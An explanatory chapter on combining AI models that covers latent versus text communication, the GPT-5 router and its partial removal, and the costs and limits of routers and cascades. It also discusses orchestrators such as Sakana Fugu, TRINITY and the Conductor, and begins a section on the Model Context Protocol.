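### Will vectors replace text?

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler predicts that coordination through text "will yield to latent-space communication", meaning that models will pass vectors instead. The speed gains make this plausible for models that one developer trains or adapts to work together. The soft-prompt experiment gives reason to doubt it for a large and changing collection of services like the one he proposed in 2019, because developers need to be able to replace the parts of such a collection. The experiment is only indirect evidence, since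 a soft prompt is an instruction to a model rather than a message from another model.

Tests on caches support the same conclusion. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, gave a model a passage with the answer blanked out, while a copy of the model read the full passage. The first model answered 18% of questions correctly with the blank and 66.5% with the full text. The researchers then gave it the copy's keys, each replaced by the most similar key the model had produced on other texts. Accuracy fell to zero, because even a slightly wrong key can direct attention to the wrong token.

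The model did much better when it kept its own cache and consulted the copy's alongside it. With a small trained adapter, it did as well as if it had read the full passage. But caches from a different model family gave no benefit. Fu and colleagues did connect different families, but they trained a fuser for each pair. Ten models that all exchange messages would need 90 fusers, one for each direction between each pair, and replacing one model would mean retraining 18 of them. Changing the task may also require more training. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) found no detectable benefit from reusing a trained vector channel on new tasks.

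Text avoids this drawback because nearly every language model can already read it. Vector channels also require access to a model's internals, which companies that sell models as a service seldom provide. Deng and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that agents in every deployed system of this kind still communicate through text.

Vectors also make a system harder to inspect. Drexler expects modular systems to remain understandable because their parts have defined interfaces, but people cannot read an interface made of vectors. A person or a program can check a table of sales figures before a calculator uses it, but neither can check a cache directly. Liu suggests keeping text wherever people need to oversee the work or connect systems from different organisations, and using vectors for intermediate steps.

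LatentMAS has a debugging mode that converts its vectors into readable text. This could help developers find mistakes, but the text shows only what a message contains. Zhang and Emu point out that the receiving model may ignore that information and respond to something else in the message.

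## Choosing a model for each request: the GPT-5 router

A router can combine whole models without having them share vectors, by picking one for each request and giving it the user's message as text. ChatGPT began using a router in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes for minutes, before it answers.

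The router based its choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools, and any explicit instruction such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it using data on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often the answers were correct. When a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over.

The router's choice of model could affect whether an answer was right. Without web access, the reasoning model scored 55% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and the fast model scored 46%. These scores come from testing each model separately, so they don't show how often the router chose well.

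### Complaints and partial removal

OpenAI wanted the router to replace a menu of models that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". But many users disliked losing the choice of model. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and that some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. Others missed older models they had grown attached to. OpenAI brought back one of these, GPT-4o, and said it had fixed faults in the routing. It also let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

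In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got the fast model unless they selected the reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, gives two likely reasons. An unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of daily users because people did not want to wait for the reasoning model. OpenAI said only that feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat experience.

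The other likely reason was cost. Altman had said shortly after the launch that the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. If a reasoned answer costs ten times as much as a quick one, the first increase raises the average cost of an answer by about half, and the second nearly doubles it. Altman's figures also suggest that very few free users had been choosing reasoning by hand. They do not show how many of the additional reasoned answers were better than a quick answer would have been.

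Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. OpenAI moved it into a settings menu in March 2026 (Devicebase, *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT*, 2026) and retired it for the Plus and Pro plans in September (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

| Plan | Automatic switch to more reasoning | Manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Removed | A Think button |
| Plus and Pro | Removed | A choice of thinking levels |
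| Business | Available as a setting | A choice of thinking levels |
| Enterprise and Edu | Removed, except in workspaces set up for medical routing | A choice of thinking levels |

ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety reasons. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, some older models may also route requests about personal finance. These remaining uses depend mostly on the subject of a message, which is probably easier to recognise than its difficulty.

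### One model with adjustable thinking

OpenAI planned from the start to combine the fast and reasoning models into one, and has now largely done so. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a paying user who selects GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at every thinking level from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra at the top level, Pro. Free and Go users get a smaller model, Luna, whether or not they press Think.

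A model can also adjust its own thinking time, stopping early on easy questions and continuing on hard ones. Training can encourage this by rewarding correct answers and penalising length, as DeepSeek did with its specialists. OpenAI introduced a version of this with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Willison (2025) explains in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* that the Instant model could decide whether to think before answering, and the Thinking model could adjust how long it thought. A router still chose between the two, which Willison found more confusing than the original arrangement.

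A model that controls its own thinking has information that a router lacks. A router has to judge a maths problem from its wording, but a model that has started on the problem can keep working if the obvious method fails. Users are also less likely to notice a change in the middle of a conversation, because there is no second model with a different style or different knowledge.

Reducing a model's reasoning can also save more money than switching to a smaller model. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) lists March 2026 prices of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $5 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. At those prices, 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer from Opus cost 8.25 cents. Leaving out the reasoning saves 7.5 cents, which brings the cost down to 0.75 cents. Having Haiku write the answer instead saves only another 0.6 cents.

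But 0.6 cents per answer comes to $6 million for a company that handles a billion simple requests. A single model also cannot draw on another model's strengths, so adjustable thinking replaces only routing like GPT-5's, which chose between a quick answer and a considered one. Robert Nishihara of the software company Anyscale told Goldman that another advantage of a system of several models is that a developer can upgrade one part without retraining the rest.

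### Sending a request up

The simplest routers choose between a weak, cheap model and a strong, expensive one. They estimate the probability that the strong model will give the better answer, and send it the request if that probability passes a threshold. RouteLLM, one such router, learns to make this estimate from records of which answers people preferred. As the threshold rises from 0 towards 1, the share of requests sent to the strong model falls from all to almost none.

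Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests, 700 easy and 300 hard. Both models answer 95% of the easy requests correctly, but the weak model answers 40% of the hard ones correctly and the strong model answers 80%. Each request has 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At the March 2026 prices for Haiku and Opus, whose input tokens cost $1 and $5 per million, a request costs 0.6 cents with the weak model and 3 cents with the strong one.

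If the two models' errors are independent, the strong model is right and the weak one wrong on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of hard requests and 0.95 × 0.05 = about 5% of easy ones. A router that estimated these probabilities perfectly and used any threshold between them would send all the hard requests and none of the easy ones to the strong model. The two models together would then answer 905 requests correctly for $13.20, while the strong model alone would answer the same number correctly for $30.

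Real routers send some easy requests to the stronger model and some hard ones to the weaker model. If the router sends 80% of the hard requests and 20% of the easy ones to the stronger model, the company gets 881 correct answers for $15.12. Sending the same number of requests there at random costs the same and gives about 831 correct answers, so the router adds about 50.

With more than two models, the router needs a score for each. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, use

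*U* = (1 − λ)*p* − λ*c*

where *p* is the predicted probability that a model will answer correctly, *c* is its cost on a common scale, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much cost matters. The router picks the model with the highest *U*. For two models, this means sending the request up when

*p*_strong − *p*_weak > (λ/(1 − λ)) × (*c*_strong − *c*_weak)

Suppose the strong model costs 1 and the weak model 0.2. If λ is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The strong model's advantage on hard requests is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which exceeds 0.2, so those requests go to the strong model. If λ is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.8 and every request goes to the weak model.

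A *nearest-neighbour* router estimates the probabilities with a very simple method. It converts the request to an embedding, finds the most similar requests in its records, and checks how often each model answered them correctly. More elaborate routers use a neural network trained to make the same prediction.

### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade checks the weak model's answer before deciding whether to call the strong model, so it has more information to go on than a router does. But when it does call the strong model, the response takes longer and incurs the cost of both models.

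In the same example, the weak model gets 785 requests right and 215 wrong. A perfect check would send only those 215 to the strong model, for a total cost of $6 + 215 × $0.03 = $12.45, plus the cost of checking. If the models' errors are independent within each group, the cascade gets 962 right. This oracle ceiling is higher than the strong model's score because the cascade keeps correct weak-model answers to requests that the strong model would have got wrong.

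| System | Correct answers (of 1,000) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model only | 785 | $6.00 |
| Strong model only | 905 | $30.00 |
| Random choice, 38% sent up | 831 | $15.12 |
| Router with 20% errors in each group | 881 | $15.12 |
| Router that always recognises difficulty | 905 | $13.20 |
| Cascade with a perfect check | 962 | $12.45 |
| Cascade that flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones | 921 | $13.52 |

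The cascades would probably do worse in practice, since real models tend to make the same mistakes. If the strong model can answer everything the weak one can, even a perfect check gives only 905. Good checks are also hard to find outside areas such as code. A cascade that sends more than 80% of these requests to the strong model costs more than using the strong model for everything.

*LLMRouterBench* tested FrugalGPT, a cascade, and HybridLLM, a router that chooses between two models based on how difficult it predicts a request will be. Both had trouble saving money without falling below the accuracy of the best single model.

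### How far routers fall short

Most routers perform about equally well, whether simple or complicated. Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five collections of questions. The best averaged 77.01%, and a simple nearest-neighbour router averaged 76.95%. On average, only 0.22 percentage points separated the top five methods on each collection. Even the best versions scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle ceiling.

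Part of that gap might be due to luck, since a single lucky guess by any model raises the ceiling. To check this, Lu and colleagues had nine models answer each question in one collection ten times, and counted a model as correct on a question only if most of its answers were correct. The ceiling fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so most of the gap remained.

The researchers suggest that routers mainly learn which models are good overall. This works for most questions but fails when only a few models answer correctly, because those models often aren't the best on average. In the same collection, questions that three or fewer of the nine models answered correctly made up 14% of the total but accounted for about 65% of the gap.

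Lu and colleagues gave eight routers about 13 times as many example questions, used larger networks to process the questions, and trained those networks further, but accuracy rose by an average of only 1.24 points. They conclude that routers may need to use part of each model's attempt before choosing, which would make them more like cascades.

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists average scores from *LLMRouterBench* for a pool of 20 small models. The scores show how much of the possible improvement comes from recognising the type of task.

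| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 48.79% |
| RouterDC | 61.33% |
| Best single model | 68.01% |
| Best router (Avengers) | 71.94% |
| Best model for each test, chosen afterwards | 73.10% |
| Oracle ceiling | 91.64% |

The embedding-based RouterDC did worse than the best single model. Avengers, which groups similar questions and uses the models that did best on each group, closed about 17% of the gap between the best single model and the ceiling. Choosing one model per test would have closed about 22%. Good routers therefore achieve most of what a table of task types could, as in Lee's experiment, but little more.

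Adding more models to the pool is not an easy solution. *LLMRouterBench* found that the ceiling rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and that a small, well-chosen pool could have a higher ceiling than a larger random one.

### Saving money or adding capability

Routing can save money by using cheaper models where they are good enough, or add capability by using models that succeed on different tasks. The evidence for saving money is stronger. With 13 leading models of 2025, the best routers in *LLMRouterBench* matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the best single model, at up to 31.7% lower cost. When optimized for accuracy instead, they beat GPT-5 by at most 4%. Both figures somewhat overstate the routers' performance, because the researchers picked each router's best setting after seeing the scores.

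Commercial routers may do much worse. OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, has an automatic router that scored 24.7% below GPT-5 in the same tests. The router chose from its own pool of models, so its score may partly reflect that pool rather than its choices, but a customer who wanted accuracy would have done better with GPT-5 alone.

A router's savings should also be compared with the savings from switching to a single cheaper model. On a test of calling software tools, Hua and colleagues found that Qwen3 Next 80B, an open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.6 at 70% accuracy for one thirty-second of the cost. A developer who discovers this can switch to the cheaper model and doesn't need a router.

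The GPT-5 router could add little capability. If the reasoning model was at least as good as the fast one on nearly every kind of request, as in the worked example, even the best possible router could only match the quality of its answers while saving time and money. Time may have mattered more to OpenAI's users than to researchers, who have mostly measured accuracy and cost. In *LLMRouterBench*, two models had similar accuracy and cost on a customer-service test, but one took about 32 seconds to respond and the other about 262. The study's researchers knew of no router designed to balance accuracy, cost and speed.

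### Choosing models that fail differently

A system can also send a request to several models and then select the best answer. This helps little if the models have the same weaknesses, so *FlexRouter* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chooses models as a set instead of taking those with the highest individual scores.

FlexRouter gives each model a predicted quality *q* for the request and calculates the cosine similarity *K* of each pair of models' embeddings. The score of a pair is

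*q*₁² × *q*₂² × (1 − *K*²)

Suppose models A, B and C have qualities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.7. The similarity is 0.95 between A and B but only 0.2 between A and C. The pair A and B scores 0.06 and the pair A and C scores 0.38, so FlexRouter pairs A with C, even though B is better than C on its own. For larger sets, it uses a determinant that extends the same formula, and it stops adding models when the next one would contribute too little.

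FlexRouter chose sets of up to ten models from a pool of 3,811. At least one model in the set was right 86.3% of the time on average, compared with 83.3% for a method that scored each model separately and picked the top ten. With a pool of 5,000 models and easier tests, the figures were 99.1% and 98.0%.

These percentages measure how often at least one of ten answers is correct. A finished system would also have to identify that answer, so its accuracy could be lower. Models can also score well by giving different answers, even if none of them knows which is right. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, FlexRouter's sets included a correct answer 99.8% of the time. Ten models guessing independently at random would do so 99.9% of the time. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a complete system that selects a final answer.

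### When the best model depends on the others

Choosing models separately can give very poor results when the models have to work in sequence. AgentOpt, software by Hua and colleagues, tests combinations of models on a developer's own tasks. In one experiment, a planner model received a question that required several facts, and it could pass work to a solver model with search tools. The researchers tried nine models in each role, 81 combinations in total.

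Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model in the group, but using it in both roles reached only 31.71% accuracy. The best combination, at 74.27%, used the small Ministral 3 8B as planner and Opus as solver. Opus was a poor planner because it tended to answer from memory. In seven of the nine combinations with Opus as planner, the solver never ran, so its search tools went unused.

This result is partly due to a fault in how the experiment divided the work. A stricter instruction to delegate, or search tools for the planner, might have changed the ranking. The pattern was also much weaker in other tasks. When Opus answered maths questions and a second model criticised its answers, the choice of critic changed accuracy by at most 2.9 points. On a science exam that needed only one model, Opus did best.

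A developer cannot reliably fill each role with the model that looks best for it in isolation, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because nine models give 81 combinations for two roles and 59,049 for five. Testing all 81 on 199 questions cost $51.90. AgentOpt's most effective search method tests each combination on a few questions, then focuses on the combinations that look promising or that it has tested least. It found nearly the best combination and cut the cost of testing by 62% to 76%. The result is a fixed assignment of models to roles, which the developer may need to test again whenever a better model appears.

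## A model trained to direct other models: Sakana Fugu

AgentOpt's search ends with a fixed assignment of models to roles, whereas Sakana Fugu uses a model trained to make a new assignment for each request. The Japanese company Sakana AI released Fugu in June 2026 and sells it as if it were one model. A customer sends a request to one address and gets one answer, but models from several companies do the work. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), these included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at launch.

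The product started with two versions, Fugu and Fugu Ultra. Fugu is a router that picks one worker per turn, so it can switch models partway through a long task, such as repairing a program. Fugu Ultra is an orchestrator that plans a workflow of up to five steps and assigns a worker to each, which takes longer. Fugu is based on TRINITY and Fugu Ultra on the Conductor. Sakana's researchers published both research systems in December 2025.

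### TRINITY: choosing a model and a role

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun et al., 2025) used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to coordinate seven much larger ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The small model reads the request and everything the other models have written so far, but its own text is discarded. An extra layer, the *head*, computes ten scores from one of the small model's internal vectors, seven for the models and three for the roles.

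A model in the *thinker* role plans the solution or criticises the existing work. A *worker* does the calculation or writes the code, and a *verifier* accepts the current answer or returns it for revision. The process ends when a verifier accepts the answer, or after five turns.

In one example, TRINITY was given a depreciation problem. It first chose a model to act as thinker and break the problem down, then one to do the calculation, and then one to act as verifier, checking the answer and looking for edge cases. Each model received the full transcript up to that point.

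Training adjusts only 19,456 numbers in this system. Of these, 10,240 are weights in the head, which turns a vector of 1,024 numbers into ten scores. The other 9,216 are scaling factors inside the small model. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, however good the plan was.

Xu and colleagues trained these numbers with an evolutionary search called sep-CMA-ES. Each round creates about 32 slightly different copies of the numbers and runs each copy 16 times. The next round starts from a weighted average of the copies that scored highest. Suppose one number starts at 0.20, and is 0.26 in the best copy and 0.22 in the second best. If the best copy counts twice as much, the new value is (2 × 0.26 + 0.22)/3 = 0.247. The search also adjusts how widely it varies each number.

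Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly here because each number has only a tiny effect on a reward that arrives once per task. With a similar budget, REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, reached 25.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while the evolutionary search reached 61.5%. Training the head to imitate the best choice for each question reached 59.2%. Imitation works for choosing a single model, but finding the best sequence of models and roles over five turns would have taken more than 80 billion model calls.

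### From TRINITY to Fugu

Fugu drops the three roles to save time and only chooses a model. Its training starts with imitation. Sakana AI ran every worker several times on a large set of questions with known answers and averaged each worker's scores. If worker *j* has the average score *r*ⱼ on a question, the head learns to give it the probability

*p*ⱼ = exp(*r*ⱼ/τ) / (sum of exp(*r*ᵢ/τ) over all workers *i*)

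where τ controls how strongly the best worker is favoured. With scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and τ = 0.3, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If two workers are almost equally good, they get almost equal probabilities, whereas a single "correct" label would treat the second one as a mistake.

An evolutionary search then improves Fugu on whole tasks from coding assistants, again with a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. This stage matters because a model that plans well may be unreliable at editing files or reacting to error messages, which single questions don't show. In one test task, Fugu had GPT-5.5 start merging two versions of a program. When the merge produced a conflict, Fugu switched to Opus, which found that neither version contained the required solution and wrote a new one.

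### The Conductor: writing the plan

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained the Conductor, a model with 7 billion parameters, to answer each request with three lists: the worker for each step, the written instructions for the workers, and the earlier results each worker can see.

One request asked for a program that counts the "complete" subarrays of a list, meaning the unbroken stretches that contain every distinct value in the list. The list (1, 2, 1) has three. The Conductor wrote this plan:

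| Step | Worker | Instruction | Earlier results it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 2 | Find an efficient way to count complete subarrays | None |
| 2 | Model 0 | Write that method in Python | All |

The software runs the steps in order and returns the last worker's output as the answer. In other plans, two workers attempt the problem without seeing each other's work, and a third compares the results.

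A plan earns 0 if the software cannot read the lists, 0.5 if it can but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. Training uses GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for its specialists. If four plans for the same question earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, their average is 0.625, so training makes the first two more likely, the third slightly less likely and the fourth much less likely.

The Conductor trained on only 960 problems, but it generated 64 plans per question over 200 rounds of four questions, which gave it 51,200 plans to learn from. The workers were identified only by number, so it had to learn their strengths from results rather than from text it had trained on about GPT-5 or Claude. Early plans were sensible but included no checking. Later plans used planners and verifiers, and were longer for harder tasks. Multiple-choice questions usually got one or two steps, while programming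 problems often got three or four. For programming, the Conductor learned to have Gemini and Claude plan and GPT-5 write the final code, which worked far better than having GPT-5 plan.

### Adding tools in Fugu Ultra

Fugu Ultra keeps the Conductor's plans and rewards but lets the workers use tools. If every worker sees all the previous tool calls, later workers tend to follow the first one's path and add little. Sakana AI therefore hides each worker's tool calls from the others during a workflow and passes on only the results that the plan allows. Once the workflow ends, workers in the next one can see its tool calls, so they don't have to find the same files again.

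One task was to set up a server for a software package. GPT-5.5 built the server, checked it and got a response. Fugu Ultra then asked Opus to list everything that could go wrong. Opus found that the response had come from a different server, left running by accident, and that the build had several faults. GPT-5.5 received this list and finished the job correctly.

### Scores against the workers

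The technical report compares both versions with the three named workers, each set to its maximum reasoning effort. The last row averages the eleven tests.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Fugu | Fugu Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 82.1 |
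| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 87.8 | 88.5 | 85.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder programming) | 84.8 | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts) | 84.2 | 83.3 | 84.1 | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 53.5 | 58.9 | 56.1 | 60.1 | 58.7 |
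| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 |
| Long Context Reasoning | 67.7 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| MRCR v2 (finding details in long texts) | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 93.6 |
| Average | 70.2 | 67.5 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 74.4 |

Fugu Ultra beats its best worker on seven tests, ties on one and loses on three. Its average is 3.9 points above GPT-5.5, the best single component. Fugu also beats the best worker on seven tests but loses on four, two of them by a lot.

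A lookup table that used the best worker for each test would average 72.8. Fugu scores lower, mostly because it trails Opus by 10 points on SWE-Bench Pro. It may have used Opus too little, or the scores may not be comparable, since Anthropic measured Opus and Sakana measured Fugu. Fugu Ultra scores 1.5 points above the lookup table, so choosing the best worker for each type of task would be enough to produce more than half of its lead over GPT-5.5.

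Differences in testing may also explain some of the gains. Sakana fixed a fault in its LiveCodeBench software that made some correct programs fail, and updated software libraries for SciCode for the same reason. But on both benchmarks, it took the workers' scores from tests run elsewhere. Fugu Ultra led by 2.4 points on LiveCodeBench Pro, which is a fairer comparison because Sakana ran the workers itself.

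Sakana also tested longer projects. In one, each system ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model, and repeated the process three times. Fugu Ultra's average error was 0.9774 and the best single model's was 0.9781, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Fugu Ultra's lead was much clearer when the systems wrote programs to work out the reading order of old Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered over the page. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with an expert's reading, Fugu Ultra scored 0.776, the best single model 0.642 and Fugu 0.473. The test had only 25 pages, which Sakana had prepared for it.

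Both single models and Fugu have improved since June. Sakana AI's current product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, states that version 2.0 of Fugu Ultra has the best or joint-best score on five of eight tests. One of the five is an internal Sakana test, and none of them is in the June table, so the results are hard to compare with June's. The training data for version 2.0 ends on August 28, 2026, and its pool does not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

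### Extra attempts or different competencies

Fugu Ultra's gains could come from extra attempts and checking rather than from workers whose skills complement each other. Workflows have at most five steps, but workers can use their tools without limit, and the technical report doesn't give the number of calls or tokens, so its comparison is not compute-matched. The two earlier papers have better evidence on this question, though for older models.

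Nielsen and colleagues replaced every worker in the Conductor's plans with GPT-5. This kept the planning, the instructions and the extra calls, but removed the differences between models.

| System | AIME 2025 | BigCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 90.8 | 32.8 | 82.3 | 68.6 |
| Conductor with only GPT-5 | 93.3 | 33.5 | 82.6 | 69.8 |
| Best single model for each test | 90.8 | 37.5 | 84.8 | 71.0 |
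| Conductor with all seven workers | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 | 72.9 |

The full Conductor gains 4.3 points over GPT-5, but only 1.2 of them remain when GPT-5 is the only model it directs. The other 3.1 depend on having different models. The results differ across the three tests. On AIME, a maths competition, the whole gain comes from extra calls to GPT-5 and is less than one question out of 30. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, nearly all of the gain comes from using models that are better than GPT-5 at that test. GPQA Diamond is the only test where the mixed team clearly beats both GPT-5 with extra calls and the best single model, by about five questions out of 198.

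TRINITY's results suggest the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues kept the three roles but gave every turn to the same model. The averages below cover four tests of maths, general knowledge, reasoning and programming. The scores for models working alone come from Nielsen and colleagues, who used the same tests and output limits.

| Model | Alone | All three roles in TRINITY |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
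| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0 | 61.1 |
| All seven models | – | 70.4 |

Planning and checking helped GPT-5 a little and did nothing for the other two. Most of the gain came from using several models. Much of that was probably simple routing, since picking the best model for each of the four tests would average 68.5. From the small model's internal vectors alone, a simple classifier could always identify which test a question came from. As in Lee's experiment with a seven-row table, much of the benefit comes from recognising the type of task.

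Extra turns still helped on hard programming problems. Without limits on output, TRINITY scored 82.3% on LiveCodeBench with at most two turns and 86.3% with six. GPT-5, its best component, scored 83.8% alone, so TRINITY needed more than two turns to beat it.

Some workflows combine both effects. Fugu Ultra once had Gemini and GPT-5.5 separately answer a question about the video game Heroes of Might and Magic III, and they made different mistakes. It then called Gemini again, which identified the correct parts of both answers and combined them. Neither original answer was enough on its own, so a router could not have solved the question, but two of the three calls went to Gemini.

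### Giving the single model more computation

The fairest comparisons let the single model use as much computation as the team. Xu and colleagues had each model review and revise its own answer up to five times. Gemini then wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens as TRINITY but averaged 64.2, compared with TRINITY's 70.4. Another comparison raised the limit on each answer from about 4,000 tokens to 20,000. This was less of a test for GPT-5 because it averaged only about 1,200 tokens even on programming problems.

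Voting was a stronger baseline, as it was in the debate results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, a majority vote over five answers from Gemini scored 91.57%, and TRINITY scored 91.56%. The Conductor scored 93.1% and used fewer than half as many tokens as Gemini's vote. Voting is also harder to use for programming, where two correct answers are rarely identical.

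All these comparisons limited the models to minimal reasoning, which probably favours the teams, because a model that cannot reason for long gains more from another model's plan or check. On the four tests in the TRINITY comparison, the Conductor led the best single model by an average of 8.2 points with minimal reasoning (72.4 to 64.1). When every model could reason at length, it led GPT-5 by an average of 1.1 points (80.5 to 79.4). The Conductor had trained with the minimal setting, so further training might have widened this gap. Still, the result suggests that letting one strong model reason for longer can provide much of what a team adds.

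### Training the orchestrator

A strong model is not necessarily a good orchestrator. Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 the Conductor's instructions without training it for the role. With all seven workers, it averaged 60.0 on four tests, compared with 72.2 for GPT-5 alone. It relied too much on weak models, for example by asking one to make the final check, which often ruined the format of a correct answer. With only the three strongest workers, it averaged 70.0, still below its score alone. The trained Conductor, a far smaller model, averaged 75.6.

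The written instructions help too, mainly with programming. Nielsen and colleagues trained a version that could choose workers and arrange the steps but had to give every worker the same instruction, to solve the user's question. It scored 58.6% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 64.3% for the full Conductor. On the other three tests, the difference was less than one point. Programming problems have many constraints, so a worker probably benefits more from being told which part to do and how.

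### What the orchestrator is paid to save

Neither TRINITY nor the Conductor is rewarded for saving money, but the Conductor still learned to use about three steps on average instead of five. On MMLU, it cost 0.9 cents per question, compared with 1.4 cents for five answers from GPT-5. One GPT-5 answer would therefore cost about 0.3 cents, a third of the Conductor's price. Across the four tests, the Conductor cost 2.4 cents per question. A system that asks all seven models and has one of them combine the answers cost 4.9 cents and scored 10 points lower than the Conductor. RouterDC cost 0.6 cents and scored 20 points lower than the Conductor.

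*ToolOrchestra*, which Su, Diao and colleagues published in November 2025, includes cost in the training. Its orchestrator has 8 billion parameters and can call search engines, a code interpreter and other models, including GPT-5. It is rewarded for a correct outcome, for using less money and time, and for following the user's preferences about which tools to use. A reward for accuracy alone would not discourage expensive calls that help only slightly. On Humanity's Last Exam, the orchestrator scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was about 2.5 times as efficient.

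Sakana now sells a version with a similar aim, Fugu Max, which balances quality against cost. It charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while Fugu Ultra charges $5 and $30 for requests of ordinary length. Customers of the basic Fugu currently pay the rate of the most expensive model involved, however many models take part. In January 2027, they will switch to fixed rates of $5 and $25, with higher rates for very long inputs.

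### Depending on other companies' models

Sakana AI presents Fugu as protection against the risk of depending on one supplier. Its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, cites export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which showed that access can disappear overnight. If one company withdraws a model, Fugu can send the work to another.

That protects customers from losing the service, but not necessarily from losing quality. In June, Fugu Ultra's lead on software repair depended on Opus, which scored more than 10 points above the other two named workers. Without Opus, the system would have had to make up that difference through better planning. Sakana has since changed the pool. According to the product page, Fugu Ultra 2.0 uses open and specialised models and doesn't rely on any individual company's proprietary frontier model.

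Replacing a worker also takes some retraining. Fugu's head has one output for each model, and what it has learned about a model's strengths may not apply to that model's successor. Sakana AI expects to spend about two weeks on training and testing whenever a new frontier model comes out. Nielsen and colleagues made the Conductor more flexible by training it further with a random selection of workers for each question. It could then work with only the open-weight models, and did better with them than Claude Sonnet 4 did alone. It also lost no performance when it had the stronger models.

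Customers can exclude particular models from Fugu, for instance to keep data away from a certain company, but the model pools of Fugu Ultra and Fugu Max are fixed. Sakana keeps the routing secret, so a customer who gets a wrong answer cannot see which model made the mistake or whether another model checked the answer.

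## A common interface to tools: the Model Context Protocol

Fugu Ultra's workers can use tools, but someone has to connect each tool to the software that runs the model. Developers used to write a new connection for every data source, which made connected systems hard to scale, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that any application or tool can use.

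### Counting connections

If *M* applications each use the same *N* tools, developers have to build *M* × *N* custom connections. With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of *M* + *N*. Ten applications and 200 tools need 2,000 connections without the standard and 210 with it. Adding an eleventh application takes another 200 custom connections, or one with the standard.

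The saving depends on how many applications share a tool.

| Ten applications | Custom connections | With a shared standard |
|---|---|---|
| All use the same 200 tools | 2,000 | 210 |
| All use the same 5 tools | 50 | 15 |
| Each uses 5 tools that no other application uses | 50 | 60 |

### One call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant how fast a company's sales have grown, and the figures are in a financial database. The database's owner runs an MCP *server*, a program that offers tools to AI applications. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) explained that a server can also offer ready-made prompts and documents for the model to read.

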